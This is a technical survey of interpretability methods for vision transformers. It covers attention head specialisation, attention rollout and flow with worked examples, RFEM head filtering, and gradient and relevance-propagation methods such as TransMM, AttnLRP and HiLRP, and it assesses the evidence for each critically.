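Unlike CLIP, most ViTs have no text encoder to compare with. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) learn a linear map that carries the contributions of another model's components into CLIP's space, and apply it to models including DeiT, DINO, DINOv2 and Swin. They rank components by their importance for a chosen feature rather than giving each head one label, which also works if several heads share that feature. The map adds a source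 of error, since a description that fits after the mapping may partly reflect how CLIP groups images.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) cites the work on CLIP as evidence that heads in image encoders specialise. Its own experiments change heads in language models, including models that process an image encoder's output, so they provide no further evidence about heads in the encoders.

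### Object heads and background heads

In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether some heads attend to objects and others to background, and whether this requires attention across the whole image. They trained two 32-layer ViTs on the same data, each connected to a small language model. One had full attention in every layer. In the other, 28 layers had chunk-window attention, which divides the tokens into separate windows of 64 and lets each token attend only within its window.

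For each head, the researchers added up the attention that each patch received from all tokens. They computed the probability p that a randomly chosen object patch received more attention than a randomly chosen background patch. A value near 1 indicates an object head, a value near 0 indicates a background head, and 0.5 means no preference. The head's score for an image is the larger of p and 1 − p, so both kinds of preference count equally. Averaged over images, layers and heads, the score was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with chunk windows.

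The average head ranked a pair of patches in its preferred order about 61% of the time in one model and 58% in the other. This preference is modest, but some heads in the published heatmaps have a much clearer one.

The score does not depend on mean attention distance alone. In further models, overlapping windows raised it to 0.588. Arranging the patches row by row, so that each window covered a more coherent area, raised it to 0.600 while the distance barely changed.

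He and colleagues also scored 16 released models. The eleven with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five with chunk windows scored between 0.584 and 0.586. Four of those five are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with the same image encoder design, and the fifth has an encoder of the same dimensions. The five are therefore close to a single case, which makes the clean separation between the groups weaker evidence than it looks.

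The score takes the larger of p and 1 − p separately for each image, so a head that switches between objects and background from one image to the next can score as high as a consistent one. He and colleagues report that heads kept their preference across the images they analysed, which partly answers this concern.

They then replaced the value outputs of selected heads with averages. The mean result on 23 tasks fell by 1.25 points when they did this to the eight heads with the highest scores, and by 1.07 when they did it to the eight with the lowest. They conclude that single heads are interchangeable and that specialisation matters only collectively. But they describe ranking the heads by p itself, so the lowest eight may be background heads rather than unspecialised ones. If so, the experiment shows only that object heads and background heads matter about equally.

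Replacing all 16 heads lowered results by 13 to 17 points on three tasks that rely heavily on vision. The model needs these heads as a group, but losing so much attention could cause this drop whatever their roles were.

It is also unclear whether a higher score makes a better model. Across eight attention designs, the score correlated strongly with average task performance after 8,000 training steps (r = 0.86), but less strongly after 10,000 (r = 0.66, no longer statistically significant). Within the full-attention model, the score fell from 0.627 at step 2,000 to 0.604 at step 10,000, while average task performance rose from 21.4 to 38.7. Because He and colleagues trained each design only once, they cannot tell how much of the difference between designs is due to chance.

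### The pull of the image centre

Nozawa and colleagues looked at whether attention heads specialise in different regions of the image. They trained a large ViT on ImageNet with the DINOv2 method and averaged the class-token attention map of each of the last layer's 16 heads over the validation images. In nearly every head, most of the attention fell near the centre of the image.

The central blobs might appear because the heads prefer the centre itself, or because they follow objects, which photographers tend to place there. Walmer and colleagues found the same blobs for DINO and MoCo-v3 and favour the second explanation, but an average map cannot distinguish the two. Cropping the photographs so that the objects lie near a corner would show whether the attention moves with them. The object score of He and colleagues has the same problem, because a head that always attended to the centre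 would count as an object head for most photographs.

Nozawa and colleagues wanted heads that cover different regions, so they added two training losses. Both start from a random box in the image:

- For the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives only the content of the box. The student receives the whole image, but its last layer keeps only the five heads that attend most to the box. It sets the outputs of the other eleven to zero and multiplies the five by 16/5 to make up for the loss. The student then has to match the teacher's output.
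- For the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the image with the box covered, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside it.

The heads that attend to a region therefore have to supply its content. With both losses, the average maps of different heads peaked in different parts of the image.

On a scale where uniform attention has an entropy of 1, the mean entropy of a single head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, so heads became more selective on average. The entropy of the map averaged over heads hardly changed, from 0.927 to 0.917, so together the heads still covered much of the image. The gap between the two values, which would be zero if all heads had the same map, grew about fourfold. These entropies were computed on individual images, so they show only that heads differ within an image. The evidence that each head tends to attend to its own region comes from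 the maps averaged over images.

Overlap with the outlines of ImageNet objects rose from 63.7% to 67.3%, but nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.3% and training took almost twice as long.

A search task provides some evidence about what these heads output. Given a picture of several objects, the model had to find other images containing one chosen object. Nozawa and colleagues kept only the two heads that attended most to that object. On the COCO dataset, this raised the share of correct images among the first 100 results by 1.0 percentage point for the ordinary model and by 3.2 points for the model trained with the new losses. The search used the model's output, and the attention weights were used only to choose the heads, so the chosen heads must have carried some extra information about the object. The effect was small in the ordinary model. The larger effect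 came from losses designed to produce it, so it isn't evidence that heads divide up the image without those losses.

### How labels go wrong

Researchers can easily find a head that seems to have a role when they have hundreds to choose from. Suppose that, purely by chance, each head gives more attention to dogs than to the background in half of all images. The probability that a given head does so in five images in a row is 1/32. A large ViT with 24 layers of 16 heads has 384 heads, so about twelve of them would look like dog heads. A few striking examples therefore cannot rule out chance. Researchers can guard against this error by choosing a head's label using one set of images and testing it on another.

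A head can also have several roles. Its output might mostly encode colour when the class token attends to flowers and mostly encode number when it attends to a crowd. TextSpan would first list whichever varied more across the images, and a person who names the head after the first few descriptions would miss the rest. Anyone who then ablates the "colour head" also removes its information about number, and may wrongly attribute the whole effect to colour.

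Labels also depend on the dataset. Colour varies widely across ImageNet but hardly at all across chest X-rays, so TextSpan would have to describe a colour head in other terms if it were given X-rays, even though the network had not changed. He and colleagues recomputed their object score on charts, using a brightness threshold to mark lines, bars and text as the "objects". The full-attention model scored 0.627, higher than on photographs. A head that simply attends to high-contrast patches could score well on both, so "object head" would be the wrong name for it.

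Roles can also change during training. In the middle layers of the same model, the share of heads that favoured objects fell from 92% at step 2,000 to 76% at step 10,000.

Finally, a single head may be the wrong unit to label. Several heads can share a role, or a role can account for only part of one head's output. A study of head contributions, discussed later with ablation, finds little specialisation at the level of whole heads.

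## How are attention maps from many layers combined into one heatmap?

The layers of a ViT mix information between tokens, so a high attention weight in the last layer doesn't correspond to the pixels at that position. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) described this problem for text models and proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted rollout a few months later, and it has been a common choice for ViTs since.

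### Attention rollout

Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of one token's content that comes from another. Suppose the class token takes 70% of its content from the collar's token in layer 2, and the collar's token took 80% of its content from the ear in layer 1. Then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the class token's content came from the ear by that route. Other routes may lead from the ear to the class token, so rollout adds up the products for all of them. Matrix multiplication does this for every pair of tokens at once:

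1. Run the image through the model and keep the attention matrix of every head.
2. In each layer, average the matrices over the heads to get A.
3. Replace A with Â = 0.5(A + I), where I is the identity matrix, which has a 1 where a token meets itself and 0 elsewhere. This represents the residual connection.
4. Multiply the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

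5. Take the class token's row of R, drop the entry for the class token itself and arrange the rest in the patch grid.

Here is the calculation for a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token and patches a and b. Each bracket lists the weights on the class token, a and b, in that order.

| Layer and token | Attention weights | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
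| Layer 1, patch a | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, patch b | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Layer 2, class token | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) |

The last layer's attention is 7 times higher for a than for b. In the rollout, the score for a is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.395. The full row is (0.36, 0.395, 0.245), so the score for a is only 1.6 times the score for b.

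If we leave out the identity matrix and multiply the raw attention weights, the row becomes (0.04, 0.28, 0.68), and b outweighs a by 2.4 to 1. After layer 1, 80% of the content in a's token comes from b, so attention to a in layer 2 mostly picks up b's content. With the identity matrix included, a's token keeps 60% of its own content and a stays ahead. The order flips when the share assigned to the residual connection drops below 2/7, or about 29%.

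The ranking of the patches therefore depends on an assumed constant. Dosovitskiy and colleagues briefly describe averaging the heads and multiplying the layers, but they don't mention a residual term, so readers can't tell from the description which version produced the published maps.

### What rollout assumes

Abnar and Zuidema get the constant by writing a layer's output as V + AV = (A + I)V and then rescaling each row of A + I to sum to 1. This gives the residual connection and the attention step equal weight, which would be reasonable if the two vectors being added were about equally long. But in the measurements by Raghu and colleagues described earlier, the ratio of these lengths differed between the class token and the patch tokens, and the difference reversed halfway through the network, so no single constant fits every token and layer.

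Rollout's residual weight of one half is probably too low for patch tokens. If every token attended evenly to all 197 tokens in all twelve layers, the residual terms would preserve only 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, of a token's original content at its own position. The patch at that position would barely stand out from the others in the rollout. But Raghu and colleagues used the CKA similarity measure to compare last-layer tokens with patches of the input image, and found each token most similar to the patch at its own position. CKA doesn't measure how much of a token's content came from each patch, and real attention is uneven, but the finding suggests that ViT tokens mix less thoroughly than rollout implies.

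The right share for the residual connection may also vary with model size. According to Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, the class token's residual connection can separate the output of large DINOv2 models from the patch features that the last layer reads, whereas in smaller versions the two correspond closely. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a newer method that estimates the residual share separately for each layer, instead of fixing it at half, by comparing the causal impact of the attention path with that of the residual connection.

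Averaging the heads also assumes that they contribute equally, even though one head may add a long vector to the token and another almost nothing. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward steps and the value vectors, whose effect in ViTs is covered in a later section. Like raw attention, it gives the same heatmap whichever class is being explained. Its values are never negative, so it can't show that a patch counted against a class. Some later methods weight the attention matrices by gradients before multiplying them, which makes the result class-specific.

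Rollout still has advantages. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers it as a direct readout of how the model routes information, because it is computed from the attention matrices the model used to process the image. That is a good reason to use rollout for studying routing. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* relies on every step of rollout being differentiable, which allowed training to adjust the model until its rollout map resembled human attention.

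### Why including every layer can blur the map

Multiplying many attention matrices tends to make their rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this with a classical result on matrices whose rows add up to 1. The difference between two rows p and q is half the sum of |p − q| over all entries, which is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that don't overlap. Let κ be the largest difference between any two rows of a matrix. For a product of such matrices, κ is at most the product of the individual κ values:

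$$\kappa(R) \le \kappa(\hat A^{(L)})\cdots\kappa(\hat A^{(1)})$$

With perfectly even attention, κ is 0.5 in each layer and falls to 0.0002 over twelve layers. At that value, the class token's row is nearly identical to every other token's, so the heatmap shows which patches attention draws on in general and little that is specific to the class token.

Biccari and colleagues observed the rows converging with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They did not test ViTs. The bound alone doesn't guarantee convergence, because κ can stay close to 1 when tokens attend to different places. They also state that rollout describes how attention spreads and does not causally explain the prediction.

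In ViTs, researchers have found that including some layers in the product makes the heatmap less accurate. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* plots the class token's attention in every layer of DeiT-Tiny, a very small ViT. Attention was noisy in the early layers and shifted towards the background in the final ones. Rollout over a selected range of layers, which excluded the noisy early ones, estimated patch relevance more accurately than either last-layer attention or full rollout.

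Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, tested a wider set of methods that score every pair of tokens in each layer and then combine the layers by rollout. In some variants that set negative scores to zero, the repeated multiplication drove nearly all scores to zero. This can't happen in plain rollout, where each row always adds up to 1. Mehri and colleagues instead ran an attribution method from each starting layer to the output and added up the resulting maps. Starting the sum at the middle layer instead of the first often improved the results further.

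Skipping the early layers assumes that tokens in the middle of the network still represent their own patches, the assumption Abnar and Zuidema set out to avoid. If ViT tokens stay as close to their own positions as Raghu and colleagues found, the error from skipping those layers may well be smaller than the noise it removes.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the network as a system of pipes. Each adjusted weight in Â is the capacity of a pipe between two tokens in neighbouring layers, and a patch's score is the largest amount that could flow between the class token at the top and that patch at the bottom. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the minimum weight along a route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so finding the largest total flow requires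 a maximum-flow algorithm.

The two-layer example can be solved by hand because no two routes to the same patch share a pipe. Patch a can receive 0.3 through the class token in the middle, 0.35 through its own token and 0.05 through b's, for a total of 0.70. Patch b can receive 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.50. The score of a is 1.4 times that of b, a slightly smaller ratio than in rollout. Flow is calculated separately for each patch, so the same capacity of 0.35 counts in full for both. This tends to make the scores more even. Flow also depends on the residual constant. Without the identity matrix, a scores 0.5 and b scores 1.0.

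Abnar and Zuidema report that the computation required is proportional to dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, with d = 12 and n = 197, that is about 466,000 steps for rollout and 217 billion for flow, ignoring constant factors. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches, which multiplies the computation for flow by about 256. This is a serious obstacle for images, which even small models split into more tokens than many sentences contain.

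In the original experiments, which used text, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the answer depends on "key". They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and recording how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. They also computed importance from gradients. The table gives the average rank correlation with each measure over 2,000 sentences.

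| Source of the scores | Correlation with word replacement | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow through all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods clearly improve on last-layer attention in the word-replacement test, but raw first-layer attention does almost as well as rollout. Since first-layer tokens still stand for single words, this supports the view that last-layer attention is hard to interpret because its tokens mix information from many words. It also weakens the case for combining layers. On a second model, a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods had almost no correlation with gradients: 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because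 they made many simplifying assumptions.

Later results on text are mixed. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) masked the highest-scoring words in five datasets and measured how much the predicted probability dropped. Flow did better than raw attention at finding influential words in four of the datasets, and rollout did worse than raw attention in four.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) defend flow on theoretical grounds in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. They argue that flows through the tokens of a single layer are Shapley values, while raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht reply that the proof fails because a maximum-flow problem often has more than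 one solution.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute a single flow for the whole network, which in the example runs from the class token to all three inputs together. The total is always 1, but the part that reaches a can be anything from 0 to 0.70, depending on how the flow is routed. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that leaves only one solution. Even then, the payoff being divided is the total flow of attention, not the class score, so we can't use the guarantee to determine how much the prediction depends on a patch.

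### Filtering the attention of each head

A newer attempt to improve attention-only maps tries to remove the noise statistically. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that averaging the heads lets flat, uninformative ones dilute the strong ones. Their method, RFEM, keeps the heads apart. It adds the identity matrix to each head's attention matrix, then multiplies head 1 of all the layers together, head 2 of all the layers, and so on. For ViT-B/16 this gives twelve combined matrices. In each of them, RFEM computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries and filters them:

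$$\bar A_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge \mu + K\sigma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then adds up the twelve filtered matrices, weighting each by the largest entry it had before filtering, and draws the class token's row as the heatmap. The setting K determines how unusual an entry must be for the filter to keep it. Scores were generally highest with K between 0.5 and 1, and fell when the filter was much looser or stricter.

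The class-specific variant, RFEM-Class, first multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight. The remaining steps are the same.

Multiplying the maps of same-numbered heads across layers is hard to justify. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, since every head reads tokens to which all the heads below have contributed. Renumbering the heads within a layer, along with their learned matrices, would change RFEM's map but not the model's predictions. Abnar and Zuidema had warned against treating heads as separate streams. To study a single head, they used that head's weights in its layer and combined the heads in all the layers below.

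The filter also relies on unusually large values being informative. In some ViTs, patches of plain background receive a lot of attention, and the filter will keep them.

Ayyar and colleagues tested RFEM on MexCulture, a dataset of photographs of Mexican buildings that the model classifies by architectural style. For 284 of the photographs, eye-tracking data show where people looked while judging the style. The table's deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are removed in the order the heatmap ranks them, so lower is better. The last column is the probability that a heatmap gives a higher score to a point where people looked than to one where they didn't. SAW is rollout with gradient-weighted attention, so it is the natural baseline for RFEM-Class. AttnLRP is a relevance propagation method.

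| Method | Deletion score | Correlation with gaze | Ranking of gaze points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.702 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.450 | 0.773 |
| SAW | 0.296 | 0.458 | 0.788 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.489 | 0.807 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.417 | 0.615 |

Filtering improves on both baselines in every column and adds almost no time, since RFEM takes 0.012 seconds per image and rollout takes 0.011. But the gains in the deletion score are small compared with its standard deviation across images, which is about 0.15 to 0.18. Using gradients lowers the score more than filtering does. On 1,000 images from SALICON, a dataset of more crowded scenes, rollout, RFEM and RFEM-Class had practically equal deletion scores of 0.324, 0.323 and 0.321.

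Another test compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first, and a larger gap is better. On 5,000 ImageNet images, RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69. A map that marks the centre of every image scored 1.26. Filtered attention takes little compute and is competitive on these results, though it is not the most faithful method on ImageNet.

Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with human perception should take precedence over other criteria because people use the maps. The gaze results measure this agreement, called plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness. On the same dataset, AttnLRP matched gaze much less well than RFEM but did better on both tests that remove pixels, scoring 0.90 against 0.64 on the second. RFEM did far better when pixels were added to an empty image.

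The human data are also limited, because SALICON records where people pointed a mouse as a substitute for where they looked. People tend to look towards the middle of a photograph, so some of the agreement may come from a shared bias towards the centre. Ayyar and colleagues used the centre map as a baseline for removing pixels, but they report no such baseline for gaze.

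## How do gradients and relevance rules tie a heatmap to a class?

Attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained, so they can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog" in a photograph of both. Most remedies use the gradient of one class's logit with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast that logit changes as the weight increases. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" usually differ, so the heatmaps can differ too.

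### What the gradient adds

In a single head, the class token's output is o = Σ A_j v_j, where A_j is the attention weight on token j and v_j is that token's value vector. If g is the gradient of the class logit y with respect to o, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_j} = g \cdot v_j$$

The gradient thus depends on the value vectors. In the toy example from the first section, patch A had a weight of 0.67 and the short value vector (0, 0.1, 0, 0), while patch B had a weight of 0.24 and the value vector (0, 0, 2, 0). Suppose g is (0, 1, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, −1, 0) for "dog". Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives A a score of 0.07 for both classes, but gives B a score of 0.49 for "cat" and −0.49 for "dog".

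The vector g also reflects every step between the head and the logit, including the later MLPs. In the last layer, the gradient is zero for the patch tokens' rows of the attention matrix, since those rows can't affect the prediction.

However, each gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. The model can't make that change, because softmax makes every row add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers others. A gradient for one class also doesn't compare that class with others. Fur may raise the logits for both "cat" and "dog" and so appear in both heatmaps. The gradient of the difference between the two logits would show what favours "cat" over "dog".

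### Two methods by Chefer, Gur and Wolf

The first method, from 2020, combines gradients with relevance, a share of the class score that fixed rules assign to each number inside the network. Chefer and colleagues compute a heatmap as follows:

1. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every attention weight.
2. Assign a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and 0 to all others. Pass this relevance backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed positively.
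3. In each head, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, and set negative products to zero.
4. Average the results over the heads, add the identity matrix, and multiply the matrices of all layers as in attention rollout. The class token's row is the heatmap.

The second step needs care where the network adds or multiplies two computed inputs. If a residual connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. These parts still sum to 1, but each is much larger in magnitude than the original relevance and can grow further at the next step. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts to prevent this.

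Their second method, known as TransMM, needs no relevance rules. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced it in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* for models that combine images and text, but it also works for a plain ViT:

1. Start with R equal to the identity matrix, because each token initially contains only its own content.
2. Go through the layers from first to last. In each, multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads to get Ā.
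3. Update R, and after the last layer read the class token's row:

$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign outside the bracket means that negative values become zero.

In the first layer of a model with one head, the class token might attend to patch a with a weight of 0.7 and a gradient of −0.2, and to patch b with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 1.5. The products are −0.14 and 0.15, so a scores 0 and b scores 0.15, although a received seven times as much attention. In a later layer with the same product for b, b's token might already contain content from a, with a score of 0.3 in R. The update would then also add 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 to the class token's score for a.

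Setting negative products to zero hides evidence against the class. More attention to patch a would have lowered the logit, yet patch a gets the same score as a patch that no head attended to. Zeroing can also change the sign of a patch's average across heads. If one head gives a patch a product of 0.15 and another gives it −0.90, the average is −0.375, but TransMM computes 0.075. A patch that mostly counts against "cat" can therefore be highlighted in the heatmap for "cat".

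Chefer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the class by computing deletion scores on ImageNet, based on the model's accuracy (lower is better). The 2020 method scored 17.03% with heatmaps for the predicted class and 16.04% with heatmaps for the true class. An older relevance method scored 41.94% and 41.93%, so starting from one class's score is evidently not enough to make a heatmap class-specific. The differences can only be small, though, because the predicted and true classes are the same whenever the model is right.

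The gradients modestly improved the heatmaps for the predicted class. When Chefer and colleagues replaced them with the attention weights, the score worsened from 17.03% to 18.23%. Many ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can do well on them without separating classes. Images with several labelled objects would test more directly whether the gradients help separate classes.

### Weighting heads, layers and features

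Three newer methods combine gradients and attention differently. *GMAR* (2025) gives each head a single weight, computed from the absolute or squared gradients of its attention weights, and then applies rollout. This ignores the gradient's sign, so a head that lowers the class score can get as much weight as one that raises it. The published algorithm also uses one set of head weights for all layers, which links same-numbered heads across layers, as RFEM does.

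On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, *GMAR* reports better results than plain rollout on all four of its measures. The comparison includes only rollout and Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show whether one weight per head works better than TransMM's separate gradient for every attention weight.

*FocusViT* (AISTATS 2026) multiplies attention by class gradients, weights the heads and skips some layers. It chooses the layers by measuring faithfulness on validation images. *FocusViT* reports more faithful and sparser heatmaps than existing methods, but only competitive robustness and class sensitivity. Selecting layers by a faithfulness score gives the method an advantage on that score, so an improvement on an unrelated measure would be stronger evidence.

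In the thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Sula (2026) instead uses gradients of the class logit with respect to learned features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each patch, Sula combines the strength of its features with their gradients. The resulting number, called a gate, strengthens or weakens the patch in TransMM's attention maps before TransMM updates R. To score highly, a patch therefore needs both attention and features that matter for the class.

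Sula tested this feature-gradient attribution on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images, and reports no case in which it did worse than TransMM. It improved on TransMM by 1.8% to 10.8% on a test that removes pixels, and by 9.7% to 43.0% on Faithfulness Correlation, which relates the scores of masked regions to the change in the output. The larger percentages are hard to interpret. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports average Faithfulness Correlation between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and model tested. If Sula's starting values were similarly low, a 43% gain could be very small in absolute terms.

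### Dividing the class score

Gradient-weighted attention ranks patches, but its scores don't add up to anything in particular. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, aims for scores that do. It starts with the class logit and divides it among the inputs of each step, going backwards until it reaches the image. Its central requirement is conservation, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes as the contributions in each layer adding up to the prediction logit:

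$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = y$$

If the logit for "beagle" is 9 and the ear's pixels have a total relevance of 5, a conserving map attributes 5 of the 9 logit points to the ear. TransMM's scores are not measured in logit points.

Relevance can be divided in different ways and still be conserved. Suppose a unit adds contributions of 3, 2 and −1 to give an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 4. All the rules in the table preserve this total.

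| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions (ε-rule) | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Positive contributions boosted by 25% (γ-rule, γ = 0.25) | 2.86 | 1.90 | −0.76 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only (z⁺-rule) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

Only the first rule matches the effect of removing an input, since removing the third input would raise the output by 1. But this rule produces noisy heatmaps in a deep ViT. The γ-rule reduces the noise by giving more weight to positive contributions, which makes evidence against the class less prominent.

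### AttnLRP and the steps that gradients handle badly

For a linear step without a constant term, multiplying each input by its gradient gives contributions that add up to the output. This fails for three kinds of step in transformers, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for them.

Attention multiplies pairs of computed numbers, such as an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, which give a product of 2. Input times gradient assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value. These add up to 4, so the method counts the output twice. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. This equal split is also the Shapley value if removing a factor means setting it to zero, because removing either factor makes the product zero.

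Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the class score is the first number, 0.6, its gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), so input times gradient gives (0.384, −0.384). These parts add up to 0, not to the score of 0.6, because doubling both inputs would leave the normalised vector unchanged.

AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. In the example, dividing by a fixed 5 assigns 0.6 to the first input and 0 to the second. This preserves the total but leaves out a real effect, since a larger second input would increase the length and lower the score.

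Softmax is the hardest step. If x_i is a scaled query-key product, s_i the resulting attention weight and R_i the relevance that reached this weight, AttnLRP computes the relevance of x_i as

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares a token's share of the relevance with its share of the attention. In the toy example, patches A and B had products of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.67 and 0.24. If each weight has a relevance of 0.5, the relevance of A's product is 2 × (0.5 − 0.67) = −0.33, and that of B's product is 1 × (0.5 − 0.24) = 0.26. The relevance of A's product is negative because its high value reduced the attention on B, which supplied as much relevance with far less attention.

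The two results add up to slightly less than 0, although a relevance of 1 went in. AttnLRP assigns the difference to a constant term, because softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. It therefore doesn't strictly conserve relevance among the inputs at this step. Earlier methods either spread the constant term evenly over the inputs or passed the relevance straight through. Both older rules can assign relevance to an input that is zero, and the next step back then divides by a number close to zero. In a language-model example, Achtibat and colleagues found that the older rules led to relevances between about −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

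Ali and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then flows through the value vectors and none through the queries and keys. The resulting heatmap shows which patches supplied the content a head used, but not which content made the head attend to those patches.

For ViTs, how a method handles the softmax seems to matter less than whether it uses the γ-rule. Achtibat and colleagues compared both orders of removal, as in the ImageNet test described earlier (higher is better). On ViT-B/16, the constant-attention method scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP, which also used the γ-rule, scored 6.19. Most of the gain on this model came from reducing noise in the linear steps, not from how AttnLRP handles attention. The researchers recommend skipping the softmax step in ViTs when speed matters, and they note that γ has to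 be tuned to the model and dataset.

### HiLRP and four kinds of operation

Many newer vision models have steps that AttnLRP does not cover. Swin, for example, shifts its attention windows and merges groups of four neighbouring tokens. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues argue that researchers don't need a new rule for each design, because attention and merging are built from four kinds of operation.

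| Operation | Examples | How HiLRP passes relevance back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query and value matrices, the matrix that merges tokens | In proportion to the contributions, with the γ-rule |
| Product of two computed inputs | Query times key, attention weight times value | Through one factor, with the other treated as constant |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, layer normalisation | With the divisor or gate treated as constant |
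| Reindexing | Splitting heads, shifting windows | Along with the numbers that move |

If every step preserves the total relevance, so does any sequence of steps. A model built from these operations needs no further proof, and a new operation needs only one new rule. HiLRP uses the constant-attention rule by default. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, this rule retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

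To show why the total of the pixel scores matters, they extended AttnLRP to five models, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. They checked how often the highest-scoring pixel was on the object, and divided the sum of the pixel scores by the logit. A ratio of 1 means exact conservation.

| Model | Extended AttnLRP: peak on object | Extended AttnLRP: sum | HiLRP: peak on object | HiLRP: sum |
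|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On EfficientViT-B2, the extended method's highest score fell on the object in 93% of images, yet its scores added up to zero. Similarly, the scores in the normalisation example, 0.384 and −0.384, add up to zero, but the first input still correctly has the highest score. A test that checks only where the highest score falls cannot detect that the total is zero. This part of the argument is sound whether or not HiLRP is a good method.

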